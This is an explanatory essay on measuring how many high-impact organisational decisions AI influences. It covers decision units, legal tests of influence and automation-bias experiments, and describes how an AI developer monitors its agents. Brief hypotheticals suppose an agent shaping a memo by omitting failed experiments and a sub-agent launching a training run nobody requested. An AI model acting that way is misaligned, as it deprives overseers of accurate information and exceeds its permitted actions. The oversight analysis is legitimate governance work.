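# Counting AI-influenced, high-impact decisions in an organisation

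## What the measurement is for

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare, make and carry out decisions. A count of AI-influenced, high-impact decisions is meant to measure how much an organisation relies on AI for the decisions that matter most to it. Any organisation could use such a count, but it is most relevant to companies that develop AI, because they use their existing models to build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It found that the leading developers already use their models for AI research and development (AI R&D), which runs from proposing experiments and writing code to dividing computing power between projects. It also found that each new generation of models takes on tasks that previously needed people.

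Much of this work now goes to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited step-by-step human direction. While an early chatbot produced a snippet of code for an engineer to copy, an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program and reads the errors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own practice in *When AI builds itself*, including agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, one instruction from a person set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. An action here means a single step, such as a command, a file edit or a payment.

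A training run is the computation that produces a model. Many specialised chips process data, often for weeks, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The first and usually largest stage needs months of planning and dedicated hardware, so a decision to launch it uses resources that teams on other projects wanted.

Suppose a developer is about to launch a training run. Over two weeks, AI agents go through the records of several hundred earlier experiments, summarise which training methods held up, and draft a memo that recommends a model size, a mix of data and a start date. A committee of five senior staff reads the memo, asks for one change to the budget and approves it. Agents then write the configuration files, start the job, watch it and restart it when hardware fails. The committee formally made the decision, but agents chose which experiments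 the memo mentioned and which options the committee saw, and perhaps nobody on the committee opened the original records.

### The count and the share

A decision is a choice among options that commits the organisation to a course of action. It is AI-influenced if AI output contributed to it beyond a stated threshold, whoever formally made it. It is high-impact if its consequences pass a stated threshold of severity, reach or irreversibility. Fix a period and a scope, for instance one quarter and the research division, and two numbers follow:

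Count = number of decisions that are both AI-influenced and high-impact

Share = count ÷ number of all high-impact decisions, AI-influenced or not

The number of high-impact decisions influenced by AI can rise while their share of all high-impact decisions falls. Suppose a developer made 40 high-impact decisions in spring, 30 of them influenced by AI, and 60 in summer, 36 of them influenced by AI. The count rose, but the share fell from 75% to 60%. A manager assigning staff to check these AI-influenced decisions needs the count, while a director who wants to know whether people still settle important matters without AI needs the share.

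The share of high-impact decisions that AI influenced is easy to confuse with the share of AI-influenced decisions that were high-impact. If AI influenced 3,564 minor decisions that summer as well as the 36 high-impact ones, the second share is 36 in 3,600, or 1%. That figure seems reassuring, even though AI influenced most of the high-impact decisions that quarter.

The arithmetic is trivial, and the difficulty is in defining the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on the monitoring of its own agents. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion "decisions". This usage counts each action as a decision, so the training run in the example would contain thousands, nearly all of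 them commands that nobody would remember, whereas under the definition above it contains one, or a handful if the data mix and the start date count separately.

Influence is no easier to measure. Anthropic's study of coding sessions used an AI classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session, sort them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and credit each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This method probably suits coding sessions, but it credits each decision to only one side. In the committee's case, people gave the approval but its content came largely from agents, and a measure of influence has to include the agents' part even though people made the final decision.

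The classifier does not rate impact, so a choice of programming language counts as much as a choice of what to build. The study estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, but the price of the labour is a poor guide to the harm a wrong choice could do. For example, an agent can start an expensive training run with one command that would cost little as freelance work.

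The organisation must also decide which period and scope the count covers. The agents may draft the memo in March, the committee may approve it in April and the run may fail in June. If the finance department approved the chip purchase, a count confined to the research division omits that decision. To apply these rules consistently, an organisation needs an inventory, a maintained list of its AI systems, use cases (purposes for which it uses AI) or decisions, with their classifications. Governments already keep inventories of their own AI, but these mostly list use cases, and a single use case may cover millions of decisions.

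### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The case for counting these decisions rests on human oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the governance institute GovAI and the University of Oxford, defines oversight as both understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it so that it produces what people want. The paper then distinguishes three quantities.

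- *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs.
- *Oversight capacity* is the ability to supply it: people with the right expertise, their time, and monitoring tools.
- *Oversight achieved* is how much actually takes place.

The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight achieved. Demand depends on how likely the agents were to get something wrong and how serious a mistake would be. The calculation leaves out capacity because an organisation can have it and not use it, through negligence or to save money. In the training-run example, capacity is five experts and a complete set of experiment records. If the experts approve the memo without opening the records, they achieve little oversight.

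A count of AI-influenced, high-impact decisions is mainly evidence about the demand for oversight. Chan and colleagues argue that more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions could increase this demand, because AI failures would do more damage there. They consider only changes in demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much research speed or money to give up for assurance. A rise in the count from 30 to 36 therefore suggests that the need for oversight has grown, but there is no set number above which the count is too high.

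A rising count also doesn't prove that the gap is widening, because automation could either narrow or widen it. Agents leave extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. They may come to make fewer errors than people do, and they could free researchers' time for checking. But agents also produce more experiments, code and decisions per day to review, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand may lose the detailed knowledge needed to find mistakes. Toner and colleagues lean towards pessimism, because researchers already struggle to understand fully what current systems produce and competition leaves them less time to try. Chan and colleagues would therefore consider AI's part in high-stakes decisions together with the rate of defects in AI-generated work, and would worry most if both rose at once.

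The stakes of a single decision can also change. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI R&D speeds up, a decision to develop the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside assessment of whether R&D is speeding up, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz summarises its central estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026): capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to R&D probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

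Suppose the pace of progress does double. A developer that launches a major run every six months then gets from each launch the progress that used to take a year. Each committee approval covers twice as much, but the number of approvals stays the same. If the developer launches every three months instead, each launch brings as much progress as before and the number of approvals doubles. The need for oversight has arguably grown as much in the first case as in the second, so an organisation that wants to detect both changes has to record how much each decision commits as well as how many decisions there are.

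### Who would use the number

A board of directors could use the count to decide where a named person must check the evidence behind a recommendation before approving it. The board ultimately cares about exposure, the harm an organisation could cause or suffer if the AI behind its decisions fails. Exposure depends only partly on the count. A developer may be less exposed after ten training runs whose memos somebody checked against the original records than after one run whose memo nobody checked.

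Safety teams have a more immediate use for the measurement, because people can review only a few of the transcripts that agents produce. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a human. A team with a list of high-impact decisions and the agents that influenced them could make sure that those 50 included the transcripts leading up to the launch of a training run.

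Outside auditors would use the same list to draw a sample, trace each decision back to the AI output behind it and test whether the company had classified it correctly. They may soon have the access to do so, at least at one company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The three measurements it offers the public, outside evaluators and governments do not include a count of high-impact decisions. They cover how much AI R&D the AI itself performs, how well people can oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power.

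Chan and colleagues name three government decisions that such a count could inform: what developers must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and where to set regulatory thresholds. Toner and colleagues observe that outsiders currently depend on patchy, voluntary releases, and companies may pick what they release to support a story that attracts investment. A company that fears intervention, however, has reason to understate how much it has automated. Chan and colleagues also expect the information to be highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's strategy and how it makes decisions. They suggest reporting it confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and collecting it through staff surveys and lists of agents' permissions.

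### Measures that resemble it

Several better-known figures can seem to answer the same question, and most are easier to collect. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a research institute's proposal for a detailed list of AI research tasks, warns against "streetlighting", or extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

Adoption rates measure how many people use AI tools, but not which decisions the tools affect. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, for example, 47% of developers said they used AI tools daily. Hours saved measure effort, so a fortnight saved on drawing charts counts the same as a fortnight saved on the memo that settled a training run. The share of code written by AI counts one-line fixes together with the scripts that launch training runs. Anthropic put this share at more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, but warns that lines of code measure quantity over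 quality. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do under test conditions, not what an organisation lets it do.

The most similar measure is the share of R&D work that AI leads. Anthropic put this at 26% for August 2026, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works autonomously). AI "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Important decisions can take up very little of an organisation's work. The committee in the example may have spent an hour on the approval, in a quarter when the research division worked many thousands of hours. AI could therefore influence every high-impact decision at a developer that reports 5%, for example through an agent's memo, and none at one that reports 26%.

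## What counts as one decision

The committee in the training-run example voted once. The plan it approved contained six choices that could have gone another way: the data mix, the model size, the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model's internal numbers), the allocation of computing power, the schedule and the stopping rule (the condition for ending the run). Agents took 3,000 actions to prepare, start and monitor the run. The developer can correctly report 1, 6 or 3,000 decisions for the same event.

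The share also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose agents advised on the data mix, model size, learning rate and schedule, while people settled the computing power and the stopping rule on their own. If each approval counts as one decision, AI influenced one out of one, or 100%. If each component counts, AI influenced four out of six, or 67%. If each action counts, the share is 100% again, but only because the agents' log doesn't include people's actions.

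Counting by approval and counting by component can even produce opposite trends. For example, a developer might approve ten runs a quarter, each with the same six components. In spring, agents advise on all six components of five runs and on nothing in the other five. In summer, they advise on one component of every run. The AI-influenced share doubles from 50% to 100% when counted by approval, but falls from 50% (30 of 60) to 17% (10 of 60) when counted by component.

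### Seven candidate units

An organisation has at least seven units to choose from, listed here from coarse to fine.

| Unit | In the training-run example | What it captures | What it loses | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | The model behind the agents | Which AI products the organisation depends on | What people use them for, and how often | Purchasing and IT staff |
| Use case | "Planning training runs" | The purpose of the AI | How many choices it covers, and how large they are | Team managers, and outsiders if the organisation publishes a list |
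| Standing rule | "Restart any job that stops because of a hardware fault" | One choice that governs many later cases | The individual cases, including those the rule handles badly | Whoever maintains the policy or the code |
| Formal approval | The committee's vote | A commitment with a date, a budget and named people | The choices inside the plan, and anything nobody had to approve | Committee members and readers of the minutes |
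| Component choice | The data mix | Which parts of the plan AI shaped | Comparability, if each team draws up its own list | The people who planned the run |
| Agent session | One agent's review of old experiments | How much work a person handed over at once | Choices that people made without an agent | Holders of the agents' logs |
| Single action | The command that starts the job | Everything the agent did, in order | Which steps mattered | Holders of the logs, and monitoring software |

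No fixed factor converts one unit into another. One session may feed two approvals, and one component choice may take ten sessions.

The coarsest and finest units are the easiest to count. Staff can list AI systems and use cases from purchase records and interviews, which helps to explain why government inventories mostly list use cases. Software can tally actions, as in Anthropic's figure of more than a billion "decisions" in a month. Approvals and component choices are closest to what a director would call a decision, but they can be counted only if somebody records them. Approvals usually appear in meeting minutes, while a component choice may go unrecorded because the person who planned the run settled it in conversation.

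Chan and colleagues propose that companies record which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including no approval. Such a list doesn't show how often agents took each type of action, but it could help an analyst narrow the 3,000 logged actions to the few able to commit the organisation, such as the command that started the job.

### Whether a decision happens at a particular moment

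Organisation theorists have long doubted the assumption behind counting by approval, that the committee's vote was the decision. In *Administrative Behavior*, Herbert Simon (1997) used "decision" for any process that narrows the many actions open to a person down to the one taken, with or without deliberation. Even a typist's reflex in striking a key qualifies. Small decisions also serve larger ones. A walker contracts a muscle to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, and goes to the mailbox to send somebody information. No level in this chain is clearly the real decision, so whoever is counting has to choose one.

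Simon's example of a new street closely resembles the training run. A city has to settle the street's design, its fit with the master plan, the financing, whether to hire a contractor, how the project relates to later construction, and what Simon calls "numerous other questions of like nature". Dividing the training run into six components is just as much a convention, because a developer could split the data mix into twenty sources or treat the schedule as part of the allocation of computing power.

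The answers to such questions rest on premises, some about what matters (how to weigh traffic safety against cost) and some about facts (how long each pavement lasts). Different people supply them. Superiors set the objectives, and a single decision can combine a lawyer's knowledge with an engineer's. Menger points out in *Teorija odlučivanja Herberta Simona* that this is why the basic unit of analysis in Simon's theory is the premise rather than the decision. The committee's premises might include a release date from the executives, a budget from the finance department and the agents' claim that one data mix had beaten another. Counting premises would be impractical, since several hundred old experiments could each supply one. But they are a good place to look for AI's influence, because an agent can supply the decisive premise without having a vote.

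A more radical objection is that a decision may not be a real event. Mintzberg and Waters (1990), in *Does Decision Get in the Way?*, argued that "decision" is a construct, and Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) developed the argument in *Opening up Decision Making*. They take a decision to be a commitment to action. Researchers typically start from an action, such as buying a computer, assume that somebody decided on it, and look for the moment when that happened. But people in an organisation can act without first committing to the action, and when they do commit first, the commitment may be vague or leave no trace.

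Langley and colleagues quote a General Motors executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." Usually somebody summarised a developing position and the others nodded or gave their terms for agreeing. They also retell a story that circulated in Europe about another carmaker, whose top managers hired consultants to find out who had decided to introduce a major new model. Possibly nobody had decided. Someone may have made a speculative clay model, someone else may have seen what it implied for the engineering, and the car may have resulted from thousands of small choices after that.

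This evidence is limited to one executive's recollection and a second-hand story, which show that decisions can be hard to locate but not how often they are. The clay model also fits large training runs poorly, because somebody has to release the chips, and the release has a date, an amount and usually a person's name attached. Langley and colleagues themselves accept that machine-like bureaucracies require a formal choice and an authorisation before anyone acts. A developer that requires a sign-off for every large run is a bureaucracy in this respect, and anyone with access to the sign-off records can count them. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a survey about AI involvement to existing approval procedures, such as training-run sign-offs.

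Sign-offs make a count repeatable, but they may record a commitment long after people made it. In another example from Langley and colleagues, a board minute records the decision to build a factory, but the owner-president may have made up her mind on a site visit six months earlier. Managers could also understand the approval as anything from a minor choice of site to a major commitment to expand. If the developer reserved its chips in January, the committee's vote in April may have only confirmed a commitment that nobody could cheaply undo. A survey about the April memo would then miss an agent's analysis that persuaded the research director in January. Langley and colleagues recommend following issues forward, through meeting agendas and files, instead of tracing decisions backward. A developer could do this by opening a record when somebody first proposes a run.

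A change in procedure is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. Suppose that from July the developer lets agents start medium-sized runs without asking the committee. The number of approvals would then fall while AI's role grew. The developer can detect this by checking its sign-offs against its computing records, which list every large job whether or not anyone approved it. It would then be inferring a decision from an action, which Langley and colleagues criticise. The inference does little harm here, because the developer needs to know that it committed the chips and whether AI contributed, but not exactly when it decided.

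### Hard cases

A developer might adopt a filter that drops every web page below a set quality score, and software might then apply it to a million pages of training data. Langley and colleagues note that the point of a standard procedure is to let people act while making fewer decisions, so it makes little sense to count each page as a decision. The developer can count adopting the filter as one decision and each later change to the cut-off as another, and record the number of pages separately. But if an agent judges each researcher's request for computing time individually, the instruction to let it handle requests doesn't determine any of the outcomes. The delegation is then one decision, and each allotment large enough to be high-impact is another.

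Agents can also delegate to other agents. If a lead agent splits its review of old experiments among 20 others, a count by session rises from 1 to 21 because of a change in software design, although the committee still receives one memo. Assigning every choice to the commitment it serves avoids this. If one of the 20 starts an expensive run that nobody requested, it has made a separate commitment, and the developer should count it.

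Perhaps nobody chose the learning rate for each run, because an agent wrote it into a template in January and the next twelve runs inherited it. Counting twelve AI-influenced choices exaggerates how many decisions were made, but counting none hides an AI choice that affected twelve runs. A sign-off form that lists all six components can deal with this by allowing "unchanged default" as an entry, with the default's date and origin.

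Decisions not to act leave fewer traces than launches do. Simon included "refusals to decide" in what gradually shapes how an organisation handles the next matter. According to Langley and colleagues, the chemical company du Pont considered and rejected a multidivisional structure three times before accepting it in 1921. That is one decision if only approvals count, and four if rejections count too. An AI developer must likewise choose whether to count a committee's refusal, on an agent's advice, to delay a release for more tests. The number of things an organisation doesn't do is unlimited, so a workable rule counts a refusal only when somebody put the proposal to a person who could have accepted it.

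Finally, an agent may remove options before anyone sees them. Say the agents considered eight plans and put three in the memo. Simon defines a decision as the whole process of narrowing possible actions to the one taken, so dropping the other five plans was part of the committee's decision, not a separate one. It can still be listed as a component, which raises AI's share from four of six to five of seven, or 71%. One answer in Chan and colleagues' draft survey covers cases where AI generated the initial options and people chose among them. But the committee members can't report on the five plans they never saw. Those plans could be found only in the agents' logs, and only if the agents recorded them.

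### Why the denominator is harder to count

The denominator of the share also includes high-impact decisions that AI did not influence. These are often harder to find because they lack the logs and memos that agents leave, which an investigator can follow forward to a commitment. Langley and colleagues cite the management theorist Chester Barnard, who observed that most executive decisions leave no direct evidence. For example, a research director could decide over lunch to drop a project, and no log would record the decision even if it was high-impact.

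The gap biases the share upward. Let A be the number of high-impact decisions that AI influenced, N the number that it did not, and f the fraction of N that the organisation manages to find. If it finds all of A, then:

Reported share = A ÷ (A + f × N)

For the summer quarter in the earlier example, A is 36, N is 24 and the true share is 60%. If the developer finds only 9 of the 24 decisions made without AI, it reports 36 out of 45, or 80%. If it keeps better records in autumn and finds all 24, the reported share drops to 60% although its use of AI has not changed. If it missed the same fraction of both kinds, the share would be correct and only the count would be too low, but AI-assisted work is usually better documented.

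The practical remedy is to count decisions on a fixed list rather than try to find every high-impact decision. Chan and colleagues suggest categories such as scaling up or launching training runs, allocating computing power across teams, and deploying models. The denominator is then the number of launches, reallocations and deployments, much of which the developer can check against its technical records. This method misses anything off the list, including new kinds of decision that arise as agents take on more work. Chan and colleagues leave companies to define which decisions to track, which is partly why they rate the measure's feasibility as only low to moderate. Their draft questions also refer to "this (category of) decision", so a respondent could answer about one launch or about launches in general, but only answers about single launches can produce a count.

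### Rules for a stable unit

No unit suits every purpose, but the individual commitment, such as one training run, is probably the most useful for comparing one quarter with the next. Each commitment would have a checklist of its components. Six rules would keep the unit consistent.

1. Before the period begins, write down which types of commitment count, for instance launching a training run above a set size, moving computing power between teams, or releasing a model.
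2. Count each commitment once, whether or not anyone signed it off, and check the approvals against computing and release records. Treat approvals with a common purpose and budget as one commitment, or a team could turn one launch into six by splitting the paperwork.
3. Open the record when somebody first proposes the commitment. Count a refusal if the proposal reached a person with the authority to accept it, and report refusals on their own line.
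4. Use the same component checklist for every commitment of a given type, and mark inherited defaults. Never add components to commitments, since that counts the same choice twice.
5. Count a standing rule when somebody adopts or changes it, and report separately how many cases it covered.
6. When a definition has to change, count at least one quarter under both the old and the new version. If the old definition gives 60 decisions and the new one gives 75 for the same quarter, readers can see that the extra 15 came from the definition.

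## When a decision counts as AI-influenced

Once an organisation has fixed its list of commitments, it has to mark the ones that AI influenced. "Influenced" can mean at least three things. AI was present if its output appeared anywhere in the process. Somebody relied on AI if its output was among their reasons for the choice. AI changed the outcome if the organisation would have chosen differently without it.

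For example, a bank officer might refuse a loan after an AI system gives the applicant 38 points out of 100 and recommends refusal. The officer cites the score as the main reason, but the file also shows a bankruptcy eight months ago, and the bank refuses everyone who went bankrupt in the past two years. AI was present and the officer relied on it, but it didn't change the outcome, because the bankruptcy rule required a refusal anyway.

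| What happened | Was AI present? | Did the officer rely on it? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer cites the score, but the bankruptcy rule requires refusal anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| The officer refuses because of the bankruptcy, then opens the score | Yes | No | No |
| There is no bankruptcy, and the officer would have lent without the score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There is no bankruptcy, but software sends low scorers to a stricter team, which refuses without seeing the score | Yes | No | Yes |

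The stricter team could truthfully tell a surveyor that it used no AI, even though the applicant lost the loan because of a score. Reliance on AI and a changed outcome can each occur without the other, so an organisation can't treat reliance as a milder form of changing the outcome.

Presence is the easiest to establish from logs, but where staff search and draft with AI all day, it covers nearly every decision. Counting changed outcomes is probably more meaningful for judging whether AI is useful, but it suits oversight less well. Suppose the committee in the training-run example would have picked the same data mix without the agents' memo, so AI changed nothing. If the agents had misread the old experiments and recommended a worse mix, the committee would have approved that too, because nobody opened the records. Exposure depends on whether a different AI output would have led to a different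 decision, and reliance is better evidence of that than a comparison with what would have happened without AI.

### Where laws draw the line

Legislators and judges have had to choose between these meanings because several laws give people rights only when a machine played a large enough part in a decision about them. These laws concern matters such as loans and jobs, so they don't cover the launch of a training run, but a developer can use their tests.

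Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. EU data protection authorities said in guidance adopted in 2018 that a company cannot avoid this rule just by having an employee click "confirm". Human oversight must be meaningful and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

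The EU's Court of Justice extended the article in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court worried that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, since the lender would be unable to explain the score and the agency could say that it had made no decision. The Court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it.

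California's new privacy rules, which have a compliance date of 1 January 2027, cover technology used to "replace human decision-making or substantially replace human decision-making" (quoted in *Reminder*, a 2026 note from the law firm Taft). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

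Colorado set a lower threshold. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than negligible, and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that the state never implemented. An employer can't avoid it just by having a person check each output, according to another law firm's analysis, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026).

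Nobody can observe what an officer would have decided without the score, so an organisation can't directly test whether AI "affects the outcome". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) dealt with this in August by presuming that a score or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding and the decision agreed with it. The presumption holds unless the organisation can show otherwise. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* reports that in the October draft, the presumption covers a tool that scores staff for promotion even if the manager also interviews everyone and reads their files.

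All three laws cover a decision if the officer follows every recommendation without examining it. They differ most when the officer takes the review seriously. The Colorado column below applies the August presumption.

| What the loan officer does | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records a refusal, then opens the score | Outside | Outside | Outside, if the bank can produce the record |
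| Studies the score and the whole file, then refuses as the score recommends | Probably outside, unless the score largely settles the matter | Outside | Inside, unless the bank rebuts the presumption |
| Follows every score without opening the file | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The main dispute in Colorado was over what should be enough to rebut the presumption. The department offered two versions in August. Under the stricter one, an output would be negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and a bank could prove this with a judgement that the officer recorded before seeing the score. The looser version would exempt any output that was not "a substantial factor". A bank could then rely on an independent review by an officer with the authority and knowledge to decide, even if the officer had already seen the score.

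The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* objects that agreement between an output and a decision does not establish causation. This is correct, and the number of decisions that agree with the AI can be much larger than the number it changed. Suppose officers working alone would match the AI's recommendation on 900 of 1,000 applications, and after seeing it they switch to it on 60 of the other 100. The presumption then covers 960 decisions, although AI changed the outcome of only 60. The presumption still makes sense as a legal rule, because the bank can show how it decided more easily than the applicant can. An organisation that used it for counting would have to report the result as decisions consistent with AI advice, and estimate separately how many the advice changed.

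Lenders wanted a further exception. The American Financial Services Association's *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026) asked the department to let fixed rules on bankruptcy, late payment or credit scores rebut the presumption. This seems right for the bankruptcy in the loan example, because the rule decides the case whatever the AI's output. A credit-score cut-off is different, because the score may come from an automated system. If a lender refuses everyone below 40 points, the score determines each refusal even though a person set the rule, much as in the SCHUFA case.

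The department adopted final rules in late November 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an output may materially influence a decision under these rules if the person responsible reviews it, if it filters or narrows the information they consider, or if it makes the decision without meaningful human involvement. Enforcement could still start later than the law's effective date because the AI developer xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to seek an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

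One indicator in Colorado's stricter August version is whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the AI output, and it would transfer well to an AI developer. In the training-run example, the committee saw only the memo, which a developer could establish from file-access logs. The developer should not copy the statute's exclusion for tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review, because an agent that summarises several hundred experiments and recommends nothing can still determine the data mix by leaving out the experiments that went badly.

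### Measuring influence

Legal tests sort decisions into two groups. Psychologists have a finer measure for numerical judgements, the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

Suppose the loan officer first puts the applicant's chance of default at 10%, the AI estimates 30%, and the officer settles on 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.75, so the officer moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's estimate. The weight is 0 if the officer ignores the advice and 1 if the officer adopts it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people.

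A high weight doesn't mean AI changed the decision. If the bank refuses loans above a 20% chance of default, an officer who moves from 10% to 18% on advice of 30% gives the advice a weight of 0.4 and still lends. An officer who moves from 19% to 21% on advice of 39% gives it a weight of only 0.1 but refuses the loan. The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the initial judgement, even though such advice may make a hesitant officer confident enough to act. The formula also needs an initial judgement that AI hasn't already shaped. A committee could write down its preferred model size before opening the agents' memo, but this achieves little if its members have read agents' reports on the same experiments for months.

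The weight of an AI score in a formula is not a reliable measure of its influence on a decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample notice in which an employer tells a rejected applicant that an automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. If the interviewers gave two candidates 7 and 8, and the AI gave them 9 and 3, the averages would be 8 and 5.5. The AI would reverse the interviewers' ranking with only half the weight in the formula, because its scores were further apart.

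The override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change, is simpler to collect because an organisation can often read it from its logs. A low rate can mean that the AI gives good advice or that reviewers are inattentive. Suppose officers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2%. The AI may have made 20 mistakes and the officers caught them all, or it may have made 100 and they let 80 bad decisions through. To tell these cases apart, the bank could plant some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and count how many the officers catch, provided it corrects the rest before they affect anyone.

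Neither measure shows what would have happened without AI. To estimate that, an organisation can withhold the advice from some cases at random and compare the results. Suppose a bank shows officers the score for 1,000 applications and hides it for another 1,000, and they refuse 300 with the score and 220 without it. Leaving chance aside, the score changed the outcome in at least 8% of cases. The true figure could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if the score turned 130 approvals into refusals and 50 refusals into approvals, the net change would also be 80. The maximum is 52% (30% plus 22%), which would mean that officers refuse none of the same applicants with the score as without it. The trial can't identify which individual decisions changed.

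This works for loans, which are frequent and similar. A developer that launches ten large training runs a year has too few to randomise, and each run differs from the last. It could instead withhold the memo from two randomly chosen committee members until they had written down a view based on the original records. The comparison would be rough, since experts disagree even without AI, but it would show whether the memo tended to shift people towards one option.

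### How closely people follow AI advice

Experiments with language models suggest that neither access to AI nor a person's own account is a good guide to influence. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them randomly given access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access could have scored much higher by following it more. A count based on access would have marked every case in the GPT-4 group as AI-influenced. The median scores don't show how many individual diagnoses changed, since improvements and mistakes may have cancelled out.

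*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement in hiring. In the experiment, 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations, using CVs of controlled quality and simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. This is a reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much AI influenced them. The participants had no job or budget at stake, so professional recruiters might follow AI recommendations less readily.

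Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received only correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This design comes closest to the question about exposure because all the doctors had AI advice and only its content differed. However, the sample is small, and reviewers would probably encounter errors in far fewer than half of their cases in usual practice.

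None of these experiments studied a committee that approves a large commitment. Senior staff with time and a reputation at stake may read more critically than someone working through short cases. But the committee would have to check the memo against several hundred experiments, while a doctor can check a diagnosis against one page of symptoms.

### Influence that leaves no record

An organisation can measure AI's influence only where it knows that AI played a part. Barnes & Thornburg's note warns that an employer may unknowingly fall under Colorado's law if recruiters and managers use public AI tools without telling it. Two large surveys suggest that concealment is common. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 *Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. *Trust, Attitudes and Use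 of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, reported that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented its output as their own work.

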